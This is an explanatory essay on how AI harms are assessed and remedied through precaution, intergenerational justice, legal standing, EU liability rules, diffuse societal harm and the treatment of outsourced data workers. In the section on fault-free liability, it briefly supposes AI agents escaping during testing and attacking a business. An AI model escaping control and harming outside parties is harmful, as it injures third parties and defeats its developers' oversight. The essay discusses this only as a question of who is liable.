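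A government could cite irreversible harm as a reason either to delay AI or to proceed with it, since delay may also lead to deaths, as Bostrom argues. Precaution still seems to oblige states to investigate the danger and supervise the companies that may create it, but not to impose a worldwide ban. Druzin and colleagues object that existing rules don't address extinction directly. California has since moved toward doing so with a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control over their models.

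### What each generation should pass on

The American philosopher John Rawls based duties to later generations on fairness. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks what principles people would choose if they didn't know their place in society, including which generation they belonged to. They would agree on "just savings", under which each generation would pass on enough capital, knowledge and sound institutions for the next to build a just society. Once such a society existed, later generations would only have to maintain it.

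Rawls did not apply his rule of favouring the worst off across generations. The earliest generations are usually the poorest, and later generations cannot send them anything, so the rule would require them to save nothing for their richer descendants.

Under Rawls's just savings principle, an AI policy that made one generation rich and left the next without working courts or elections would be unjust. The principle gives much weaker grounds for objecting to extinction, because there would be no later generation to receive too little. Rawls explicitly did not imagine the original position, where principles of justice are chosen, as a meeting of everyone who could possibly live. Measures of inequality between generations have the same gap, since a last generation that used up everything would have no successors to be compared with. A follower of Rawls could still object that the last generation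 had accepted what earlier people saved and destroyed the institutions it was supposed to maintain.

### Do large numbers divert attention from present abuses?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that it ignored harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, has since developed this criticism. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but objects to how longtermists calculate them.

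Loi and colleagues mainly object that a small probability multiplied by an almost unlimited number of future people will outweigh any present violation of rights. The probabilities often come from surveys of experts about something that has never happened, so the result looks more precise than it is. Loi and colleagues also think these calculations leave out longer chains of events. For example, rights violations could weaken a democracy, which might then fail to deal with a threat to everyone's survival.

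The invented list shows when they are right. If the chance of extinction is one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected toll of item (d) is 0.1 deaths among the country's 100 million people. At $10 million a life, that is a loss of $1 million, far less than the $200 million loss from the biased hiring filter. Adding a trillion future people raises the expected loss from extinction to $10 billion, 50 times the loss from the filter. The ranking then depends on hypothetical people, and the estimate of one in a billion may be little more than a guess.

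At a risk of 1 in 1,000, though, (d) comes to $1 trillion without counting any future people. Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, likewise base their main cases for safety spending on people now alive, and Druzin and colleagues' legal argument also rests on the right to life. Someone who thinks the risk is that high can regard extinction as a present danger to existing people without accepting longtermism. The critics can still complain about guesswork and ask why anyone should believe 1 in 1,000 rather than one in a billion.

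Whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is a separate, factual question. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but money and parliamentary time are more limited than concern. Loi and colleagues point to $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. To show that this came at the expense of work on present abuses, they would need to know what the funder would otherwise have supported.

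## What if a harm has no identifiable victim or no one responsible?

Courts usually look for a victim, a loss and someone responsible, but some AI harms lack one of these. Suppose a biased filter rejects 5,000 applicants and a fair one would have rejected 4,000. A thousand people missed an interview because of the bias, but nobody can tell which thousand. If an AI search engine gives everyone slightly worse answers, the victims are easy to find, but none has lost enough to justify a lawsuit. And if a system injures someone although its developer, deployer and user all followed the rules, the victim and the loss are obvious, but perhaps nobody breached a duty.

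### Concrete injury in US courts

In US federal courts, plaintiffs must show a concrete injury, meaning a real harm as well as a breach of the law. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses an alert that compared their customers' names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software checked only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. One of them, Sergio Ramirez, found out when a car dealer refused to sell him a car.

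Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, and an appeals court approved damages of about $40 million. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the false alerts had caused a concrete injury only to the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but both sides agreed that no lender had received it in the seven months at issue. The majority compared this to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. At the rate the appeals court had approved, damages for 1,853 people would be about $9 million.

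The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion had put them at risk. The majority accepted that a serious and imminent risk can justify a court order to prevent harm, but doubted that it can justify damages if the harm never happens. In its example, a woman who gets home safely ahead of a reckless driver has no grounds to sue. On this reasoning, someone who survives when another person plays Russian roulette on them has no claim to damages either, unless the experience itself harmed them.

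Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that people historically had to show damage if they sued over a duty owed to the whole community, such as a duty not to overgraze common land, but not if they sued over a breach of their own rights, such as a trespass on their land. TransUnion owed each consumer a duty to take reasonable care over the accuracy of their file, and a jury had found that it breached that duty.

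Thomas's view is very close to the rights-based conception, and it seems the better view of the 6,332 class members' claims. The majority worried that Congress could otherwise let someone in Hawaii sue over pollution in Maine, but Thomas's distinction already rules out that suit, because the polluter owes no duty to the person in Hawaii individually. But if an AI company breaches a duty to the public as a whole, people who have lost nothing themselves can't sue on either view.

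Federal judges now apply the same requirement to AI. In *Thele v. Google*, two users complained that Google had turned on its AI model Gemini by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, where it could read private messages. Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026. According to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026), she said the plaintiffs had not alleged any effect on their own data, such as targeted advertisements. Vivian Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies in such cases, writes that the judge also found no basis for an order against Google, because users could turn the feature off. The plaintiffs could file again, and in August MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported that Gmail users had filed an amended complaint making the same accusation.

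The requirement keeps out speculative lawsuits, but it is hard for people suing over AI to meet. Only Google knows, for example, what data it trained Gemini on, and plaintiffs usually can't demand a company's records until a judge lets their case go ahead.

### What Europeans can claim

The GDPR takes a middle position. It gives people a right to compensation for non-material damage, such as distress, as well as for financial loss. Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies. One man was offended to learn that it had linked him with a particular party and claimed €1,000, although the company had not shared the guess with anyone. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR alone does not entitle someone to compensation, but that distress doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

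Many of the 6,332 could therefore have claimed compensation in Europe, if they had known about the alert and could prove that it upset them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice went a little further in 2024, in a case about data that strangers had scraped from Facebook. It treated the loss of control over personal data as damage in itself, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with more tangible damage. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software such as AI systems, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The European Parliament's summary lists death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and property damage. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) adds the loss of data not used for work, and notes that only natural persons can claim.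 Discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial losses don't count by themselves, so the directive would not help a rejected job applicant or someone whose face is in a database.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Many countries will probably miss that date. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three of the 27 member states had finished their national laws and five, including Spain, had made no visible progress. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany has since published its law.

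A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who have to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Italy has since introduced similar rules. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that also lets victims claim directly from a company's insurer. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the case for a new European law with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, but Parliament is divided. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagree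 among themselves.

### Harm to society

All these rules start from an individual who has lost something. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) argues that this leaves out part of the harm. Suppose the police use a face-recognition system that works badly for people of colour. A man it wrongly identifies suffers individual harm, and the sum of such harms to everyone in his position is collective harm. The system also causes what Smuha calls societal harm, because people of every colour, including those the police never scan, have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

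Smuha's legal point holds even if, as an economist could reply, society's interest is just the sum of many people's small interests, because people rarely go to court over a small share in a large problem. Often they don't know that a system has affected them. If they do, their loss may be too small to be worth the cost of a case. They may also have consented in return for some benefit, although the consequences fall on others, as when Ana sells data that exposes her brother Ben.

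Environmental lawyers faced the same difficulty with pollution, and Smuha borrows three of their remedies:

- Before using a system that could harm society, a company or public body would have to assess its effects, publish the assessment and, for important projects, let the public comment.
- An independent agency would monitor what AI does to society, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment.
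- Anyone could ask public bodies for information about their AI systems, take part in decisions about them and challenge unlawful decisions in court, without proving any personal harm.

The EU has adopted parts of this. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a regulator, but the Act doesn't give them a right to sue on society's behalf.

Courts have gone further for the climate. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaints of four elderly women because climate change had not affected them severely enough, but it let their association sue, and the association won. The court relied on special features of climate change, so a group that complained about AI and democracy could not count on the same treatment. The group would also have more trouble with evidence, because scientists can measure emissions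 and temperatures, while Smuha concedes that something as abstract as the rule of law is harder to measure.

### The harmless torturers

Societal harm often builds up from acts that individually make almost no difference. In the classic example, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, a thousand torturers at first have one victim each, and each turns his victim's dial a thousand times. No single turn makes the pain noticeably worse, but by the end the victim is in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's dial by one step. The victims suffer as much as before, but each torturer can claim that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

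One answer is that pain can increase by an amount too small to notice. If a thousand turns add up to one agony, each torturer adds a thousandth of an agony to each of a thousand people:

1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1.

Each torturer has therefore caused as much pain as when he tortured one person all day. This answer suits the aggregate-welfare conception. Philosophers who refuse to add up trivial complaints cannot give it, because each victim has only a tiny complaint against each torturer.

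The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 2011, without relying on unnoticeable pain, that if a victim says he is comfortable at the start and in agony at the end, his answer must change at some turn. A torturer doesn't know whether his own turn will be the one that changes it, so he risks making a noticeable difference. Julia Nefsky objected that there may be no such turn, just as no particular grain of sand makes a few grains into a heap.

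Parfit suggests that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. That seems right for the torturers, who know what they are doing together. But Parfit also imagines a lone torturer who presses his button once, when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. If he acts wrongly too, it can't be because he belongs to a group, so his tiny effect must matter on its own.

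In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz bases responsibility on shared purpose. People are responsible for what they intentionally join in, however little difference they make. This covers the junior staff of a company that runs a disinformation campaign with AI, but not a million strangers who each post one fake picture as a joke, because the strangers have no common project.

### When nobody is at fault

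A developer tests a model as the law requires. A pharmacy chain follows the developer's instructions and uses the model to answer customers' questions. The model makes a mistake that no test had revealed, and a customer who follows its advice about combining two medicines ends up in hospital. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of case a responsibility gap. He argued that we can hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does, and that nobody fully can once a machine learns for itself.

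Somebody may have been careless even when the victim has no way of knowing who. Smuha describes this problem of "many hands" at several levels. Components from different suppliers interact inside a system, several employees shape how an organisation uses it, and many organisations use connected systems.

One reply to Matthias is that the developer knew the model would sometimes behave unexpectedly and released it anyway. On similar grounds, the law has long made people who keep tigers pay if one escapes and mauls someone, however good the fence was. The Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that the customer would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was at fault. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court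 can presume the defect, the causal link or both.

The directive still contains an exception that resembles Matthias's gap. Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Reed Smith notes that countries may depart from this defence, and that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it. The same injury from the same model could therefore be compensated in Finland but not in Germany.

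The directive covers only products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, so it also leaves out harm that systems cause before release. Jahangir reports that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible during testing. A business attacked by an escaped agent can't claim under the directive at all. Victims in these cases have to rely on national law, which often requires proof of fault.

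Most economists don't object to liability without fault. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost should fall on whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply, which for hidden faults in a model is probably the developer. Someone who holds the distributive conception can add that a large company, unlike a single patient, can spread the cost over all its customers. On the rights-based conception, compensation still leaves out any admission that someone wronged the patient, though it's possible that no one did.

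### A minute a week

Loss of trust in information is a harm with many contributors and no obvious victim. Filipe Campante and colleagues measured it in a 2025 experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. They showed some readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. These readers then trusted the news, including the newspaper, slightly less (by about 0.1 standard deviations). But they also visited the newspaper's website and app 2.5% more often, and more of them were still subscribers five months later. A relatively trusted newspaper may become more valuable when people trust other sources less.

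In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could win back some support by dismissing true reports of a scandal as misinformation. This worked when people had only read about the scandal, but not when they had seen a video of it. If convincing fake videos become common, dismissing real videos may start to work too.

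These are small effects in experiments, and surveys don't show a general collapse in trust. The Reuters Institute at Oxford found in 2025 that 40% of people across 48 countries and territories trusted most news most of the time, the same share as in the two previous years. AI could still have prevented trust from recovering, but this figure can't show whether it did.

Small effects can add up to a large loss. Suppose each of the 100 million people in the invented list's country spends an extra minute a week checking whether something is genuine. If their time is worth $20 an hour, each loses about $17 a year. Together they lose $1.7 billion, more than eight times the loss from the biased hiring filter.

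A welfare sum can include this loss like any other once somebody has measured the minutes, but it doesn't identify anyone who should answer for it. A comparison between groups shows no inequality if everyone loses the same amount of time. A lawyer would struggle to find a breach, because many of the people who made the pictures did nothing unlawful and no single picture took much of the public's time. Each picture is like one turn of the dial, except that most of the people making the pictures don't know they are contributing to a larger harm.

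### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Does it need individual victims? | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Group litigation | Yes | One company causes many small losses |
| Public enforcement | No | A clear rule exists and someone breaks it |
| Duty to assess | No | Nobody has noticed the harm yet |
| Shared liability | Usually | Several companies may have caused one injury |

Group litigation makes small claims worth bringing. Hardly anyone would sue over $17, but a lawyer might take on a million such claims against one company. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that all EU countries now have procedures for collective claims by consumers.

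A group case can also help when nobody can tell who the victims are. In 1984, the American law professor David Rosenberg proposed that if a chemical causes a fifth of the cancers in a group of people, its maker should pay each patient a fifth of the full damages. By the same method, each of the 5,000 rejected applicants would get a fifth of the value of an interview. The employer would pay for the thousand rejections its filter caused, but 4,000 people would receive money for rejections they would have had anyway. Courts have mostly been reluctant to do this. In US federal courts, *TransUnion* is another obstacle, because every member of a group must have a concrete injury to receive damages. Grouping claims also can't create a duty that didn't exist, so if no one had a duty to avoid wasting a minute of each person's time, combining a hundred million claims would not make anyone liable.

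A regulator can act even when there is no victim. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026. Its transparency rules require people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, so a regulator can punish an undisclosed one without proof that it deceived anybody. But labels may also reduce trust, since Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people were less likely to believe headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true ones.

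Public enforcement also depends on officials who want to enforce the rules. The majority in *TransUnion* saw leaving enforcement to officials as an advantage, because private plaintiffs don't answer to voters. But that arrangement protects victims less well if a new government loses interest, as happened with disparate-impact enforcement in the United States.

A duty to assess harms can reveal ones that nobody would otherwise look for. Lu (2024), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, argues that small AI harms escape regulation because people can't see them, and proposes that companies assess and disclose their combined effects. Disclosure would also make the other remedies more effective, since the plaintiffs in *Thele* could have found out what Gemini read. But a company can only assess its own products. If a hundred companies each have 1% of the market for image generators, each can truthfully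 report that it has hardly any effect on public trust. Somebody has to add up the reports, which is a good argument for Smuha's monitoring agency.

Shared liability helps victims when several companies may have caused an injury. Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim can recover the full amount from any company that is liable and leave it to settle with the others. California's Supreme Court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women had developed tumours after their mothers took a drug during pregnancy, and they couldn't find out which of about 200 manufacturers had made the pills. The court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer they sued in proportion to its market share.

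Legislators could apply the same idea to lost trust by charging developers in proportion to the number of images their tools produce. This would be more like a pollution tax than compensation, because developers would pay for lawful images as well as unlawful ones. Charging less for images that carry a reliable watermark would encourage developers to limit the harm. Compensating each person for their lost time would be impractical, so the government would still have to decide how to spend the money, perhaps on fact-checking or local newspapers.

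## Does it matter where in the world AI harms fall?

Responsibility for a harm is also hard to establish when the company and the victim are in different countries. An American AI company can pay a contractor in Nairobi whose staff label training data or screen violent videos. If the work injures them, it isn't obvious what the company owes them, or whether an economist should value their injuries at Kenyan or American rates.

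### Pay and injury among data workers

Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025 for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. The most common pay was $200–300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. Sixty of the workers saw graphic material every day, and those who saw more of it did not earn more. The researchers recruited respondents through a workers' collective, whose members may have more complaints than other data workers.

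Court records give a wider range, with moderators paid about $2.20 an hour in Kenya and $18–20 in other countries (Odongo, *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, 2026). The workers also say they got about 21,000 shillings ($163) a month. At $2.20 an hour, that would be only 74 hours' work, so the two figures can't both describe a full-time job. Sama, the contractor, has said it paid four times the local minimum wage (Associated Press, *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers*, 2026).

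The evidence of injury is stronger. A senior Nairobi psychiatrist assessed 144 of the 185 former Facebook moderators who are suing Meta and Sama, and classed 81% as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). Those assessed had volunteered and were seeking compensation, but even if none of the other 41 had severe PTSD, the rate among all 185 would be 63%.

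Such high rates don't seem inevitable. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 moderators at an international company, most of them in Asia, and found moderate to severe distress in 24%. Moderators who saw distressing content daily fared worse than the others, but only 29% saw it that often.

Meta argued that it couldn't be sued in Kenya because it did not employ the moderators directly. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. The case was back in court on 19 October 2026, and Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) notes that the claims, which include forced labour and human trafficking, are still allegations. American moderators got a result much sooner. They sued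 Facebook in 2018, and in 2020 it agreed to pay $52 million to more than 10,000 of them, without admitting wrongdoing.

Workers elsewhere report similar problems. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, who described trauma, drug dependence and punishment for speaking out. OpenAI replied that it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Such interviews can't show how common these problems are.

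### Who gets the gains?

The clearest measured gap between countries is in AI use. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that two in three people use AI tools in some rich countries, compared with about 5% in many low-income ones. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South used generative AI in the second half of 2025. That gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months.

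Those who do use AI may get a worse product. Wilson and colleagues found that English makes up 57% of the data by volume on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, though only 18% of people speak it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o answered 89% of exam questions correctly in English and 62% in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language. Its o1 model, released later in 2024, scored 92% in English and 75% in Yoruba. Newer models may have narrowed the gap further.

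Claims about national income are mostly projections. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) suggests that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific, but warns that poorly prepared countries may fall behind. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected in 2025 that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, expects the AI market to reach $4.8 trillion by 2033. It also reports that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, already account for 40% of the world's corporate research spending.

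Poor countries may also lose less at first. The IMF estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies but only 26% in low-income ones. The Philippines could still lose a lot, because call centres employ many people there and the government has less money to retrain them than richer governments do.

The environmental burden doesn't divide neatly between rich and poor countries either. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025) cites a projection that data centres will use twice as much water and nearly three times as much electricity by 2030. Most of that electricity will be used in the United States and China, so much of the local strain will fall there, though the emissions affect everyone.

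The Rubaya mines in eastern Congo, which a rebel group seized in 2024, produce about 15% of the world's coltan, the ore of a metal used in electronics. UN experts estimated that the rebels were making at least $800,000 a month by taxing the trade. Not all of this harm can be attributed to AI, because AI servers use only part of the metal, and phones and other devices would need it anyway.

### Forty deaths for one

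Economists who add up these harms have to decide what a life is worth in each country. The value of a statistical life is lower where people can afford less, and a common way to adjust it is

value = $10 million × (income ÷ $86,000)^ε,

where $86,000 is roughly the average American income and ε measures how quickly the value rises with income. If ε is 1, the value at an income of $2,150, which is close to Kenya's average, is $250,000. Forty deaths there then count as much as one in the United States. Some economists recommend also trying an ε of 1.5 for poor countries. The value then falls to about $40,000, and it takes about 250 deaths to equal one American death.

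The case for local values is that they respect people's own priorities. Suppose Kenya's government required safety equipment that cost $1 million for each life it saved. Kenyans would be paying four times what they think the reduction in risk is worth, and would have less to spend on food, school fees and medicine, even though that spending might save more lives.

This reasoning assumes that the people who pay are also the people at risk. If an American company pays for the equipment, Kenyans give up nothing for it. Yet with local values, the company appears to do less harm by sending traumatic work to Nairobi instead of Texas, even if the injuries are identical. A 1991 memo signed by Lawrence Summers, then the World Bank's chief economist, applied the same logic to dumping toxic waste in poor countries. Summers later said the memo was meant to be ironic.

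The two main alternatives are to use a single value for every life, or to keep local values but apply income weights, as economists can for displaced workers. The invented example below uses $10 million as the single value and weights inversely proportional to income, so a dollar lost at an income of $2,150 counts as much as $40 lost at an income of $86,000.

| Harm | Local values | Single value | Income weights |
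|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people on $2,150 die | $5 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| 1 person on $86,000 dies | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| People on $86,000 lose $8 million | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| People on $2,150 lose $3 million | $3 million | $3 million | $120 million |

With local values, the 20 deaths rank third, below an $8 million loss to rich people, but they rank first under both alternatives. The poor people's lost money ranks second with income weights and last otherwise.

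Each alternative has a difficulty. A single value for every death, based on the world's average income (about $14,000), would be $1.6 million, so the American's death would count for less than the $8 million loss. With the steeper income weights the White House suggested in 2023, one death in the poor country would count for more than four in the rich one. A prioritarian might accept that, but someone who thinks all lives matter equally would not.

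Local monetary values for harm make sense when a country is deciding how to spend its own money. But they are a poor measure of how badly a foreign company has harmed someone, and a global ranking of AI harms based on them will mostly put harms to rich people at the top.

### What does the laboratory owe Grace?

Grace is a hypothetical content moderator in Nairobi. A contractor pays her $300 a month to review violent videos for an American AI laboratory, and she spends 50 seconds on each. She develops post-traumatic stress disorder. A moderator in Texas does the same work for $3,000 a month.

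Cosmopolitans hold that justice applies between individuals wherever they live. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz argued that trade and investment have made the world a single system of cooperation, so Rawls's rule of favouring the worst off should apply globally. If so, Grace's low pay needs a justification that people in her position could accept, and being born in Kenya is not one. Wages could still differ, because a lower wage might bring more jobs to people even poorer than she is.

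Thomas Pogge makes a different cosmopolitan argument in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). Rich countries, he argues, harm the poor rather than merely failing to help them, because they impose global rules that predictably keep people poor when better rules are possible. On his view, the laboratory profits from an unjust system that leaves Grace with few choices. Mathias Risse objects that the global order has also made most poor people better off than their ancestors. They disagree partly about the baseline, since Pogge compares the present with a just world, while Risse compares it with the past.

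Thomas Nagel rejects the cosmopolitan view in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). He argues that a state owes its members a justification for inequalities between them because it forces them to obey its laws and claims to act in their name. Since no world government does this, he thinks we owe people in other countries basic human rights and help in extreme need, but not a fair share of income. Nagel could therefore condemn forced labour in Grace's office while seeing no injustice in the gap between her pay and the Texan's.

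Nagel's view leaves Grace relying mainly on Kenya, which may not protect her. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the Kenyan government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel replied to Nagel in 2006 that people bound together by trade or by international bodies owe each other more than charity but less than full equality. That seems right for Grace, since the laboratory controls much of her working day even though it isn't a state.

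The human-rights position doesn't depend on settling this dispute. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility to respect human rights extends to its contractors, and Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* argues that this responsibility applies throughout an AI system's life, from design onward. If the laboratory sets the 50-second target, or pays the contractor too little to provide counselling, it contributes to Grace's injury and should help to remedy it. If it does neither, it should still use its leverage over the contractor to try to prevent such injuries.

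A company that drops a contractor after bad publicity may protect its reputation but leave the workers with neither treatment nor a job. In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 layoffs after Meta ended a major contract. PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya* reports that some workers blamed colleagues who had told journalists about seeing intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses.

Human rights give Grace a claim to safe work, a union and a living wage, but not to the Texan's salary. Anyone who thinks the remaining pay gap is unjust also needs Beitz's or Pogge's argument.

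### Better off than unemployed?

Defenders of outsourcing reply that Grace took the job because it was better than her alternatives. Wilson and colleagues cite a youth unemployment rate of 67% in Kenya. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski argues that if a company does nothing wrong by hiring nobody in a poor country, it is hard to see how offering people there a job they prefer to unemployment is wrong.

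Whether such jobs leave people better off is partly a factual question. Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon studied it in Ethiopia by offering factory jobs to randomly chosen applicants. The jobs paid no more than informal work, serious health problems increased, and most people quit within a year. A moderator's choice to take the job is even weaker evidence that it benefits her if nobody told her what she would have to watch, as some of the Kenyan claimants allege.

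Under exploitation theory, Grace may gain from the job and still be treated unfairly. Suppose her best alternative pays $150 a month and the laboratory would pay up to $1,500 for her work. Any wage in between benefits both sides, before counting her illness. At $300, she gets $150 of the $1,350 gain, or 11%. If she would need $200 a month to make up for her illness, she is worse off than if she had never taken the job.

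Philosophers disagree about what makes such a bargain unfair. Alan Wertheimer, in *Exploitation* (1996), compares the price with the price in a competitive market. Since thousands of people may want Grace's job, $300 could be the competitive wage, and by his test it might not be exploitative. Mikhail Valdman holds that it is wrong to extract excessive benefits from people who can't reasonably refuse. His view fits Grace's case better, because competition among desperate people doesn't make the terms they accept fair.

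Zwolinski's argument also leaves out duties that begin only when someone chooses to act. A surgeon has no duty to volunteer abroad, but if she volunteers, she must sterilise her instruments, even if her patients would rather be operated on with a dirty scalpel than not at all. Similarly, the laboratory may have no duty to hire in Nairobi, but if it hires there, it must take reasonable care of the people who do its work.

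The practical objection to better conditions is that workers could lose their jobs. Paying 1,000 moderators an extra $150 a month would cost $1.8 million a year, which is trivial for a company like Meta, with revenue of more than $160 billion in 2024. But if only Kenya demands the higher pay, the company can move the work to a country that doesn't.

An international minimum would make that harder. In June 2026, the International Labour Organization adopted a convention on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with the United States voting against. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the convention covers online data labelling and content moderation, and its rights to a safe workplace and collective bargaining apply even to people who aren't legally employees. It binds only countries that ratify it. It also may not cover Grace, because it protects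 people who get work through digital platforms, and she works in a contractor's office.

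## Can the capabilities approach join rights and welfare?

On the capabilities approach, how well people are doing depends on what they are actually able to do and be, not on their income, satisfaction or legal rights alone. Paying Grace more, for example, would do little for her illness if no clinic near her could treat it or her employer gave her no time off to go. The Indian economist Amartya Sen proposed the approach in a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later developed her own version. The approach could join the rights-based and aggregate-welfare conceptions because it sets minimums that each person can claim and also measures how far people are above or below them.

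### What people can do with what they have

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well fed or taking part in politics. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally undernourished, but only the person fasting is able to eat. A conversion factor is anything that affects how much a person can do with a resource. A bicycle gets a healthy adult to work, but it is no use to someone who is paralysed and little use where the roads are bad or men harass women who cycle.

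Sen argues that equal resources can leave people with very unequal lives, because some need more resources than others to do the same things. Suppose two people each have $20,000 a year, but one has to spend $8,000 of it on a wheelchair and taxis. Comparing their incomes would miss that this person has only $12,000 left for everything else. Maximizing total satisfaction could widen the gap, since a utilitarian would give the disabled person less money if he got less enjoyment from each dollar.

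Sen also distrusts satisfaction as a measure of welfare because people adapt their preferences to deprivation. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, researchers near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen regarded widows as one of the most deprived groups in India, so he doubted that they were healthier. If they had got used to feeling ill, a satisfaction survey would show less harm to widows than to widowers even if the widows were worse off.

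Officials could wrongly dismiss anything a poor person wants as an adaptation to poverty. Sen and Nussbaum answer that governments should usually secure opportunities and let people decide whether to use them.

### An open list or a list of ten?

Sen has never given a complete list of the capabilities that matter. He objects to theorists fixing one list for every purpose, and wants each society to choose and weigh capabilities through public discussion. Nussbaum thinks this leaves too much open, since a society that subordinates women might leave out capabilities that women need. Her own list has ten. Three concern the body: living a life of normal length, being healthy, and being safe from assault and free to move around. The others are using one's mind and senses, forming emotional attachments, planning one's own life, belonging with other people, living in contact with animals and nature,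 playing, and having some control over one's political and material surroundings. She holds that everyone is entitled to a threshold level of all ten, though each country can set the exact level. A government can't make up for censorship by building better hospitals, because people are entitled to each capability separately.

Nussbaum's thresholds work like rights, because a gain to other people doesn't cancel one person's shortfall. But capabilities also come in degrees, as well-being does. Someone who can read a bus timetable but not a tenancy agreement is better placed than someone who can't read at all.

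### A benefits office without clerks

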